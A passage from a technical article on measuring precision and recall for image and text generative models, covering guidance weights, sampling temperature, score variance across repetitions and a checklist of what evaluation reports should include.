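| Frequency-domain guidance with CADS | 0.81 | 0.61 | 8.98 |

Frequency-domain guidance has the same recall as ordinary guidance with CADS and higher precision. Compared with ordinary guidance alone, its precision is 0.02 lower and its recall is 0.18 higher. Lowering the ordinary guidance weight would also trade precision for recall, so scores at one weight can't show whether frequency-domain guidance improves the trade-off or merely acts like weaker guidance.

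Using the same weight for every model doesn't make a comparison fair either. *Acceleration of Diffusion Language Model through Discrete Average Generator* (2026) reports its best ImageNet FID at a weight of 3 with four sampling steps, but at 1.5 with eight. At both step counts, precision rises and recall falls steadily as the weight increases from 1.5 to 5.

A better comparison varies the setting for each model and plots all the pairs of precision and recall. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) does this for several guidance methods on two diffusion models. The methods are less clearly separated on this plot than on the paper's plot of FID against how often a classifier recognises the intended class. An advantage on one pair of metrics may therefore be much smaller on another.

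For language models, the corresponding setting is often the temperature T. The sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, a temperature of 0.5 changes token probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.94 and 0.06. If the original probabilities matched the data, precision and recall at λ = 1 both fall from 1 to 0.86, but maximum precision and maximum recall stay at 1 because both tokens still have nonzero probability.

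Over a long text, such changes multiply. A passage that needs the rarer token ten times becomes about 200,000 times less likely, so it won't appear in any realistic sample. Raising the temperature increases variety but lowers quality. *Exploring More to Solve More* (2026) measures variety in text diffusion models by the share of distinct word pairs. When a higher temperature pushes that share above 0.25, text quality falls rapidly.

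Scores that barely change between repetitions can still rank models wrongly. *The Fault in Our Metrics* draws 100,000 new images from each model three times, and its precision scores vary by less than 0.005. BigGAN gets a slightly higher precision than Drifting-B, a one-step generator from 2026 (0.12 against 0.11), but is far worse on every other metric in the comparison, including FID (6.67 against 1.44). All three repetitions use the same trained networks, so they don't show how much the scores would change if the models were retrained.

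### What to report

A reader can check a claim about precision or recall if the report includes:

- The embedding, with the exact network, weights and layer, and whether the code scales the vectors to length 1. A second embedding should have played no part in training the model.
- The value of k, or the number of clusters, with results for at least one smaller and one larger value.
- The number of real and generated images, and whether the real ones come from the training set or from held-out data.
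- The guidance weight, temperature or truncation, and the number of sampling steps. When the claim is that one model beats another, a sweep over these settings should replace the single value.
- The number of random seeds and the spread of the scores, with a note on whether each repetition drew new samples, reran the clustering or trained a new model.
- A real-against-real baseline from the same code and settings, next to the models' scores.
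- The full curve for every model. If the report also gives a summary such as F8, it should state whether that number stands for precision or recall.
- Generated images chosen at random, the real images farthest from any generated one, and the generated images closest to the training set, each beside its nearest match.
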